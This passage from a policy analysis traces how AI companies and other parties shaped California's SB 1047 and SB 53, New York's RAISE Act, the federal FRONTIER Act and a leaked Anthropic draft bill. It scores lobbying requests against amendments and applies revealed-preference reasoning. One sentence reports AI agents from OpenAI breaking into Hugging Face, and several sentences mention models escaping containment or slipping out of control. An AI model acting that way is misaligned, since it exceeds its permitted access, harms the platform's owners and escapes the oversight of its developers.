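| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, and let an existing agency raise the bill's thresholds | Division gone, but the agency also issues guidance and binding rules for auditors | Partly |
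| Delete the rule requiring uniform public prices | Deleted | Met |
| Delete the rule that cloud providers check their customers' identities | Kept | Not met |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Also covers reports of unreasonable risk | Not met |
| **Minor** | | |
| Relax the demand for precise, reproducible tests | Developers record tests before release instead of before training, still in enough detail to replicate | Partly |
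| Remove wording that might block outside testing | Evaluation exempted | Met |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Perjury clause removed | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of harm | Catch-all kept, with a narrow exemption for conflicts with federal contracts | Not met |
| Publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing documents with the state | Redacted plan published, but the attorney general receives documents and can see the full plan | Partly |
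| Remove whistleblower duties from contractors | Contractors need no reporting system of their own but still may not retaliate | Partly |
| Raise the cutoff for fine-tuning | $10 million minimum, without the 10 percent alternative | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a remedy, with secure storage | Bill no longer names deletion, but does not add secure storage | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept | Not met |

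Legislators granted four of Anthropic's 15 requests in full and seven in part, and refused four. Anthropic's success rate is 27 percent if only full successes count, 73 percent if partial successes count as full ones, and 50 percent if they count as half. Counting them as half also gives 50 percent for the major and minor requests taken separately.

Anthropic (2024) made much the same estimate on 21 August, when it told Governor Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The agreement is reassuring, but it comes partly from the scoring, since half points pull a score towards the middle. Legislators amended the bill once more the next day.

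The score leaves out changes that Anthropic had not requested. The California Legislature's July text would have required audits from 2028, and the final text moved the date up to 2026. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, mentioned the new rules for auditors in his summary of the amendments but not the earlier date. The July text also allowed court orders against a model only after harm or under an imminent threat, and the final text dropped that condition. Calvin explained that California law already reserves such orders for threats of irreparable injury. Anthropic still listed the attorney general's power to seek them among its concerns.

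### Did Anthropic cause the amendments?

Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August, three weeks after Anthropic's letter, which is consistent with the letter having influenced them. According to Crouse's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (2024), he said they did not reflect 100 percent of the changes Anthropic had requested. This implies that some of the changes did come from Anthropic, and such a statement from a bill's author is better evidence of cause than a match between a letter and the bill's text.

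The comparison doesn't settle the cause of any single amendment, because other parties had made the same requests. Calvin attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to stakeholders who worried about institutional overhead, and the removal of uniform pricing to start-ups and larger companies. He presented the fine-tuning cutoff as protection for open-source developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had also written to Wiener on 2 August, complaining of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry. When several parties ask for the same deletion, the formula gives each of them full credit.

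A request that only one party made is more informative. Anthropic's most distinctive idea was "full securing", which meant destroying every copy of a dangerous model except a few held under strict security. Legislators did not adopt it. The clause on the quality of safety plans is less distinctive than it looks, because the July text already required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that considered the "rigor and quality" of a developer's plan. Anthropic may have helped move the idea from a side provision to the centre of the bill.

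Some provisions also come from legislators. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed its own amendments, including the audits, so many people had already changed the text by the time Anthropic wrote its letter.

Scores can't rank parties by influence either, because parties choose how much to ask for. Anthropic promised its support only if legislators made all of its changes. Four weeks later, after they had made about half, it said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Some of its fifteen requests were evidently not essential. A company that expects to bargain has a reason to ask for more than it needs, which lowers its score, while one that asks only for what legislators already plan to do will score 100 percent.

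The formula can't score OpenAI because the company made no requests, which leaves *n* at zero. Wiener replied to its August letter by pointing out that it had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. OpenAI therefore gets no score, even though it wanted the bill to fail and the bill did.

Newsom's veto on 29 September changes every party's score. Because the bill did not become law, every request to delete a provision succeeded, every request to add one failed, and the parties that wanted no bill got everything they asked for.

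The veto message is only limited evidence of whom Newsom had listened to. Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power, whatever their use, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. None of Anthropic's fifteen requests dealt with that. Anthropic had accepted the cost threshold and wanted an agency to be able to raise it. Newsom also disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks, so he was probably not simply adopting OpenAI's case for leaving the matter to Washington. He shared Andreessen Horowitz's worry about innovation, but almost every opponent of the bill had raised it.

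### SB 53 began where the veto left off

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The draft the committee examined was already much milder than SB 1047. Developers would have to publish safety plans, but the bill set no standard for what the plans contained. It did not require cloud providers to check their customers, or developers to be able to shut a model down.

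The July draft also gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had sought unsuccessfully the year before. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, legislators had largely granted all four requests they refused in 2024. The law left out the customer checks and the catch-all category of harm, protected fewer whistleblowers, and exempted harm from the federal government's lawful activity. A researcher who compared only the 2025 versions with the 2025 letters would miss the concessions that were in the bill from the start.

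Those concessions do not prove that Anthropic's old letter had a delayed effect, because Wiener may have been following the working group or trying to avoid a second veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the group mostly recommended the policies Newsom had just vetoed, even though its members included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. SB 53's published safety plans could therefore have come from the group's report or from the safety organisations that sponsored both bills. Provisions on which these sources differ are more useful for telling their influence apart. SB 1047 dealt with companies' liability for catastrophes, the report had no serious discussion of liability, and SB 53 focused on transparency instead. That is consistent with the report being the source, although fear of another veto would have had the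 same effect.

### What changed between July and September 2025

The July column gives the bill with the amendments that the privacy committee proposed that month.

| Provision | July 2025 | Signed law | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Not known |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the heaviest duties | Not known, though Anthropic praised the result |
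| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and some contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | AI companies, according to a sponsor |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Not known |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Not known |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | The committee's chair had questioned the figure of 100 |
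| Lawful federal activity | No exemption | Exempt | Not known, though Anthropic made a similar request in 2024 |

The record can be much better for an addition than for a deletion, as the audits in SB 53 show. The privacy committee explained in writing that it was adding the audits to follow the working group's advice, and that it had delayed them until 2030 to let an auditing industry develop. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret, had about 260 bills before it when it deleted the audits and raised the revenue threshold on 29 August. The working group's report can't be the source of the deletion, since it had recommended outside assessment.

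Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided "technical assistance", and Wiener spoke with TechNet, a trade group. This list includes nearly everyone with an interest in the bill, so readers can't tell from it who wanted which change. It does add the governor's office, which had more leverage than any of the parties that wrote public letters but didn't write one itself.

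Much of the industry's lobbying was also private. Transformer reported that companies were raising their objections to SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office, and less in public than the year before. They complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The count leaves out requests made in meetings, so a company that lobbies in private can appear to have asked for nothing.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane made one of the few specific public requests. On 11 August he asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. SB 53 includes a small part of this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own.

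Lawmakers also tightened the bill in one respect. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, asked Wiener at a hearing why a catastrophe had to involve 100 casualties. The amendments of 5 September lowered the figure to 50. Mebust explained, "We had to pick a number." Bauer-Kahan is the most likely source of the change, because she questioned the figure publicly and no company had an obvious reason to want it lowered.

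### The sponsors' account and the missing records

The evidence of company pressure is strongest for the whistleblower provision. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators replaced dozens of lines with language that left out contractors and most employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He defended the result as a balance, saying that "we also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs".

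Gandhi's account is credible because he had little reason to exaggerate the companies' part in weakening his own bill. He did not say which companies asked or who supplied the wording. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it had wanted narrower whistleblower rules in 2024 and spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. But the trade associations had also objected, and any company worried about leaks would have done the same.

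Other supporters of the bill disagreed with Gandhi. Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, had backed earlier drafts and regretted the cut. An analyst who treated the bill's supporters as a single party would have to decide whether the change was a loss for them or a compromise they accepted.

Wiener said in September that he could not recall many of the details. When the Public Press asked his office who had made the edits and why, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". In November a reporter asked him whether the law protected an employee who raised a concern before any harm occurred. He said he thought it did, "before or after", but the final text does so only in limited cases. This suggests he may not have followed the late redrafting closely.

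In response to the paper's records request, the Senate Rules Committee supplied only an archive of letters to other committees. It withheld messages to Wiener and his staff under an exemption that permits secrecy but doesn't require it. The legislature also doesn't publish online who proposes each edit. Researchers can therefore date most of the changes in SB 53 to within a few days but can't identify who proposed them.

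### RAISE from passage to the chapter amendment

New York's RAISE Act is easier to follow. Because Hochul's opening draft nearly copied California's SB 53, researchers can compare the amended act with both that law and the version legislators passed in June 2025.

| Provision | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | More than $500 million in revenue for most duties | More than $500 million in revenue |
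| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The June text already reflected some industry views. Assembly Member Alex Bores said he gave the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second that December, before he introduced the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some groups engaged in detail, while venture capital firms in California declined to exchange "red lines" (marked-up changes to the text). The marked-up drafts would be far better evidence than public letters if Bores or the companies released them.

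After the bill passed, two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called on Hochul to veto it. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York State and spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other bills. Its Google ads about RAISE appeared more than 6 million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. OpenAI and Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, lobbied Hochul for a more modest change, to bring the act into line with SB 53.

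A simple count of granted requests is a misleading measure of influence. By that count, the trade groups that wanted a veto got nothing and OpenAI got nearly everything. But the demand for a veto may have made a copy of California's law look like a moderate compromise, and the trade groups no doubt preferred the amended act to the version legislators had passed.

Most of the changes follow from the request to match California. SB 53 had no release ban, so nobody needed to ask separately for the ban to be removed. Nor did anyone need to ask separately for the revenue threshold, the $1 million fine or an exemption for lawful federal activity, because SB 53 already had them. It makes more sense to treat these changes as one decision to adopt SB 53 than to look for a separate author for each.

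The best evidence about that decision comes from State Senator Andrew Gounardes, Bores's co-sponsor, who confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. He also told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. His account shows that the governor's office directly caused the changes, but not why it wanted them. Hochul may have responded to the lobbying. She may also have wanted large companies to face similar rules in both states, or preferred a text that another governor had already signed.

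The campaign money doesn't settle Hochul's motive, because both sides helped her raise it while she was deciding. The investor Ron Conway, a principal backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Bores co-hosted an event in October 2025, attended by AI experts and engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. She did not follow the balance of letters to legislators either, which had favoured the bill by 73 to 6.

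A party can get the reporting deadline it wanted but lose on what triggers it. The sponsors kept their 72 hours, presented that as a victory, and score 1 for the deadline on the distance formula. But the amendment replaced "safety incident" with California's narrower "critical safety incident", so in most cases the 72 hours now begin only after someone has died or been injured. Researchers need to score the deadline and its trigger together.

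Press accounts of the deal also differ by date. In December 2025 the Public Press reported that the sponsors had resisted pressure to copy California and had kept their stronger provisions on accountability and liability. In 2026, after the sponsors had introduced the amendment, the paper reported that it replaced nearly everything that had made RAISE stronger than SB 53. The later account is more reliable because it is based on the amendment's wording.

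The choice of starting point can even reverse the result. Suppose the companies also wanted California's $1 million limit for repeat violations. The fine fell from $30 million in the June text to $3 million, so the companies score 0.93. Now suppose Hochul's opening draft also contained the $1 million limit and the sponsors wanted their $30 million back. The fine rose from $1 million in her draft to $3 million, so the sponsors score 0.07. Both scores are positive, so each side can say the same fine moved in its direction.

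## A company's own draft set beside the federal bills

Companies raised most of their objections to California's SB 53 privately in Senator Wiener's office, so outsiders can't check what they asked for. At the federal level, however, Politico published a leaked confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October 2026, which Anthropic had been passing to lawmakers. Researchers can compare the draft clause by clause with the FRONTIER Act, the competing federal bill, and with SB 53, from which it borrows.

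### How Anthropic came to write a bill

Anthropic published a policy framework for advanced AI in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the framework, the company argued that disclosure rules were no longer enough. It also opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the leak in a public statement, much of which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to know what it could look like as a bill. Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. The draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in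 chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development were still too new to put into policy language.

In December, Amodei was less supportive of the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said some congressional offices had asked for the text, but he had not read it and the team had gone beyond its intended task. After weeks of criticism, he had a reason to distance himself from it. The draft is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff would propose to Congress, but weaker evidence of what the company's leaders want.

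### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

The competing bill grew out of the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the draft came from months of negotiation between Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that preempted state AI laws, so preemption was his aim before the text existed. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had led her to support the bill. If so, Anthropic's product helped bring about the draft, regardless of what the company's lobbyists did.

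Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the June draft contained safety duties and a three-year preemption clause, and would have written existing federal AI programmes into law. The narrower bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

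| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
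| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

The June draft applied its safety duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The new test also covers heavily funded start-ups that spend billions before they have many customers. The preemption clause now covers fewer subjects, but it no longer expires after three years.

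The record gives few clues about who asked for these changes. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Rep. Scott Peters credits "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, thanked the sponsors for adopting improvements from across the field. Neither statement links a group to a clause. Fathom's support deserves the same scrutiny as a company's, because the bill would create a licensed market for the kind of verification Fathom promotes. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed.

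The bill also contains traces of an earlier version. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, as federal bills usually do, but several clauses refer to them by letter. "Subsection (l)", for example, refers to the twelfth definition, that of a frontier model, and *l* is the twelfth letter. The references to (k), (o), (p), (t) and (v) match their definitions in the same way. An earlier draft must therefore have used letters, as California's SB 53 does. Its drafter may have worked outside the House drafting office, but a congressional aide using the state law as a template would have left the same traces.

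### Three texts side by side

The details of Anthropic's draft come from two press accounts, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second draws on Politico's report.

| Subject | SB 53 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Anthropic draft (leaked October 2026) |
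|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| What the threshold controls | Which risks a safety plan covers | Also when the government may halt a model | When a court may block a model |
| Who may evaluate | No outside evaluator required | Yearly auditors, plus evaluators licensed by Commerce for very large developers | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
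| Who pays | Does not arise | Developers hire both; auditors' fees may not depend on results | Developers may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Who can block a model | Nobody under this law | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Standard for blocking | Does not arise | Imminent catastrophic risk; courts defer to the Secretary | Foreseeable and imminent risk; the court defers to nobody |
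| Preemption | Overrides city and county rules | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Same three subjects, plus state orders suspending a model |
| Updating the rules | A state agency recommends changes to legislators | Commerce sets and revises minimum requirements | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| Company security | Developer describes how it protects model weights | Same, subject to Commerce's minimum requirements | Stronger security rules, plus provisions on containment failures and automated AI research |

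### A threshold that came from California

The dates and wording suggest that Anthropic's confidential draft and FRONTIER contain the same casualty and damage figures because both drew on California's SB 53, not because Anthropic supplied the House definition. Cimino said that Anthropic took its threshold directly from California law. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk also follows SB 53 closely, including its reference to "theft by false pretense". The figure of 50 probably goes back to Bauer-Kahan's question about SB 53.

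The drafters chose to use the number for a new purpose. In SB 53 it determines which dangers a company must write about, and the federal texts also use it to limit when the government may stop a model. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft applies that limit only to risks from bioweapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Text matching would trace the number to California but miss the decision to use it as a limit on government power.

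Cimino added that the threshold did not absolve companies of liability and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz replied that the threshold had always been a compromise between the industry and people worried about AI. He argued that incidents such as the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, had since changed the balance of power. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could block a model over such a break-in only if it threatened more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

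FRONTIER's departures from California's text are better evidence of whose preferences it encodes than the passages the two share. It drops SB 53's requirement that someone be killed or injured before a developer has to report stolen model weights or a loss of control, and it sets a 72-hour deadline, as New York does. Both changes add to companies' duties, so they probably came from safety groups or the sponsors. The fines suggest the same origin. FRONTIER keeps California's $1 million maximum but counts each day as a new violation, so a breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million.

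### Licensed or self-certified evaluators

FRONTIER would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license evaluators. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if it approved models that failed this standard, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

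Anthropic's draft replaces FRONTIER's licence for evaluators with registration. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The developer chooses the evaluator, so a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one. Under FRONTIER, a lenient evaluator could also lose its licence, and with it the right to work for any developer.

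The clauses on payment barely differ. FRONTIER lets a developer pay its yearly auditor if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, and leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators to Commerce. Anthropic's draft has a similar condition on fees. Both texts also give evaluators 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. FRONTIER appeared in July and Anthropic was still offering its draft in September, according to Mowshowitz, so if the deadline was copied, Anthropic probably took it from the House bill.

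Self-certification looks like a burden-reducing provision, since any developer subject to evaluation would benefit from cheaper and more lenient reviews. Evaluators have interests too, since licences tend to protect established practitioners from cheaper newcomers, a benefit of the kind Stigler expected trades to seek from the state. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on barriers to entry in the evaluation market.

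### Order first or court first

The two federal texts differ most on how the government would stop a dangerous model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The suspension would take effect without a judge's approval and last at most 45 days.

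The company could apply for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to justify the suspension at that hearing. No court could review the order at this stage unless the company claimed that the law was unconstitutional. The Secretary could then make a written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding to renew the order. After the final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

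Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence. Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court, with a detailed case separate from the independent evaluator's findings. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry". His reading of the clause doesn't depend on that anger, which is unsurprising because Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which the draft would override.

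Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace and chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but the standard for using it could not be so high that the government never did. In June, Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft includes a weaker version of that request.

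Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety because even there the government can get a temporary restraining order without notice, and because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that the evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. He has the better argument on these points, because a court that defers to nobody needs time and evidence, and Commerce may have little of either in an emergency. Anthropic's fear of abuse also has some basis. Commerce's export controls took Anthropic's models offline earlier in 2026, and Mowshowitz himself called the government's handling of that episode terrible and ad hoc.

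Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government that has targeted it. That explains the court procedure well, but it explains less well a clause that, Stanciuc reports, bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. FRONTIER already had a similar bar in July, which makes the Secretary's procedure the only way any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An analyst who had read only the leaked text would probably attribute the clause to Anthropic's recent troubles.

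Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, FRONTIER would protect Anthropic better than the company's own draft would against another export ban that officials justified by such a risk. It is not clear who asked for the House clause. Every frontier developer had reason to want it after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and lawmakers may have wanted one accountable procedure.

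### What the states would lose

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of FRONTIER's preemption clause. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules. States could still protect children, enforce generally applicable laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

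Anthropic's draft would override the same state laws and also leave state child-safety laws in place. But it would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a dangerous model. Cimino replied that it preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, under which courts award damages for harm. FRONTIER's list of protected state powers doesn't mention whistleblowers, so Anthropic's text may be clearer on that subject.

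The draft also conflicts with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill. It would preempt state requirements like that bill's evaluators, yet Anthropic was praising the bill at about the same time as it was circulating the draft. Anthropic may have seen the state rule as a way to push Congress towards a national one, or the staff who wrote the draft may not have consulted those working on Massachusetts.

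Cimino admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The revision would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. This change would resolve much of the conflict with Massachusetts, but it would not by itself restore the disclosure and incident-reporting laws.

He also said the draft preempted state law because some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing AI legislation that didn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. On this account, the draft included preemption at least partly to win Republican votes. An analyst therefore can't tell from the clause how much Anthropic wants preemption for itself, and should attribute the clause together with the safety duties it would help to pass.

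### Updating the rules

Hashim's other main complaint is that under Anthropic's draft, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill many of the gaps. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that regulators should be able to update rules as technology develops. SB 53 also leaves most changes to legislators, but it doesn't stop Congress or other states from going further. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, similarly said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least be able to evolve.

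Cimino listed updates as the fourth main criticism. According to Hashim, he suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the draft's other problems.

FRONTIER is more flexible but has a limit that favours companies. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans and would review them every year. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine who is covered, but not lower them. If more efficient methods let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Commerce could not extend the law to it. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. The one-way rule is burden-reducing, and there is no public record of who asked for it.

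### Where Anthropic asked for more

Anthropic's draft is stricter than FRONTIER on security. Hashim, otherwise a severe critic of the draft, calls its rules on companies' security protocols good. He also credits it with addressing containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment meant to hold it, and the risks of AI that automates AI research. FRONTIER counts a loss of control as a reportable incident and requires companies to assess risks from their internal use of models, but on security it mainly requires them to explain how they protect their weights, subject to Commerce's minimum requirements.

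As with the Massachusetts evaluators, the text alone can't show whether Anthropic wants these rules for safety or because they would cost its rivals more. But the clauses have no counterpart in FRONTIER as introduced, so if a later federal text adopts them in similar words, the leaked draft would be strong evidence of Anthropic's influence.

### Reading the differences

The leaked draft can't have influenced FRONTIER as introduced, unless an earlier version reached the sponsors before July. It is mainly useful as evidence of preferences. On the whole, Anthropic's staff were willing to accept tighter security duties but wanted the government to have less discretion over evaluators and less power to stop a model quickly.

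Not every gap in the draft shows what Anthropic opposes. Mowshowitz accepts that a circulated bill represents what a company is asking for, which may be less than its ideal, and Cimino said that the draft was incomplete. A missing clause on a new subject is therefore weak evidence of opposition. A clause that covers the same subject as FRONTIER in a weaker form, such as registration in place of licensing, is stronger evidence. Even then, the staff may have been working from the June framework and given little thought to the House bill. The company wrote in the full text of the framework (Anthropic, 2026) that it was more confident about some parts than others.

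Cimino's replies are a second source of evidence because they show what the company conceded under pressure. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause and agreed that the threshold needed another look. On the court procedure for blocking a model, he offered only to continue the dialogue. This suggests that Anthropic values prior review by a judge more than the preemption language, but the evidence is weak because a vague preemption clause is also easier to fix than a disputed standard of proof.

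### Both texts since October

In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science, Space and Technology Committee also due to consider parts of it. Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the bill. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic's draft has no bill number and no sponsor in Congress. On 7 December, about seven weeks after Cimino promised revisions, Amodei was still answering questions about it. He described the text as short of a formal bill and acknowledged mistakes in the process.

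## What companies' positions over time reveal

Anthropic praised the Massachusetts evaluators at about the same time as its staff offered Congress a draft that would override them. OpenAI withheld support from SB 53 while California was debating it, then a year later asked the state to make the law stricter. Critics see hypocrisy in these cases, while the companies say that circumstances changed. Economists use a method called revealed preference to decide when two choices conflict. Applied to lobbying, it can rule out some explanations of a company's conduct, provided the researcher records what the company expected to happen without the bill.

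### From shopping to lobbying

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's tastes from what they buy instead of asking them. If a shopper buys pears when she could have afforded apples, she reveals that she prefers pears. More generally, suppose she buys basket *x* at prices *p* although basket *y* costs no more (*p*·*y* ≤ *p*·*x*). If she later buys *y* at prices *p*′, her choices are consistent only if *x* now costs more than she is spending (*p*′·*x* > *p*′·*y*). Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference.

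A company that lobbies is choosing between a bill and whatever it expects otherwise, which might be no law, a stricter state law or federal preemption. It should back bill *B* when

V(*B*) − *C* > *q*₁V(*A*₁) + *q*₂V(*A*₂) + …

Here *V* is the value of an outcome to the company, *C* is the cost of backing the bill, and *q* is the probability the company assigns to each alternative *A*.

Suppose a mild law would cost a company $2 million a year, a strict law $10 million, and no law nothing. Backing the mild bill would cost another $0.5 million in lobbying and lost goodwill among its peers. If the company expects no law otherwise, it has no reason to back the bill. Once it puts the chance of the strict law above 25 percent, its expected cost without the mild bill exceeds the $2.5 million cost of backing it, so it does better to back the bill even though its preferences haven't changed.

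The formula treats the company's support as decisive, when support usually only improves a bill's odds. If support raises the chance of passage by δ, the company gains δ times how much more it values the bill than the expected alternative, and that gain has to exceed *C*. For a bill that is already law, δ is zero, so an endorsement isn't evidence that the company preferred the bill to its alternatives. It shows only that endorsing seemed worthwhile, perhaps for the publicity or to influence other states. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

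The consistency test for companies follows from the one for shoppers. If a company backs one option over another and later reverses that preference, some circumstance must have changed, and anyone defending the company should be able to say what changed and when.

Unlike the prices a shopper faces, a company's expectations are known only to its staff, so a determined defender can excuse any reversal by inventing a suitable expectation. Researchers should therefore record the alternative the company expected beside each position, using evidence from the time, such as vote counts, veto threats or the company's own words.

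OpenAI and Anthropic wrote letters dated 21 August 2024 about the same version of SB 1047, and both saw a case for handling the risks federally. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and pointed to progress in Washington. Amodei, writing to Newsom for Anthropic, doubted that Congress would act "in the necessary window of time" and judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The companies therefore disagreed partly about whether federal action was a realistic alternative to the bill.

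OpenAI's alternative was weaker than its letter implied, because none of the three bills it endorsed in Congress would have imposed safety duties on developers. One would have backed the new federal AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third concerned AI education.

### Cheap statements and costly ones

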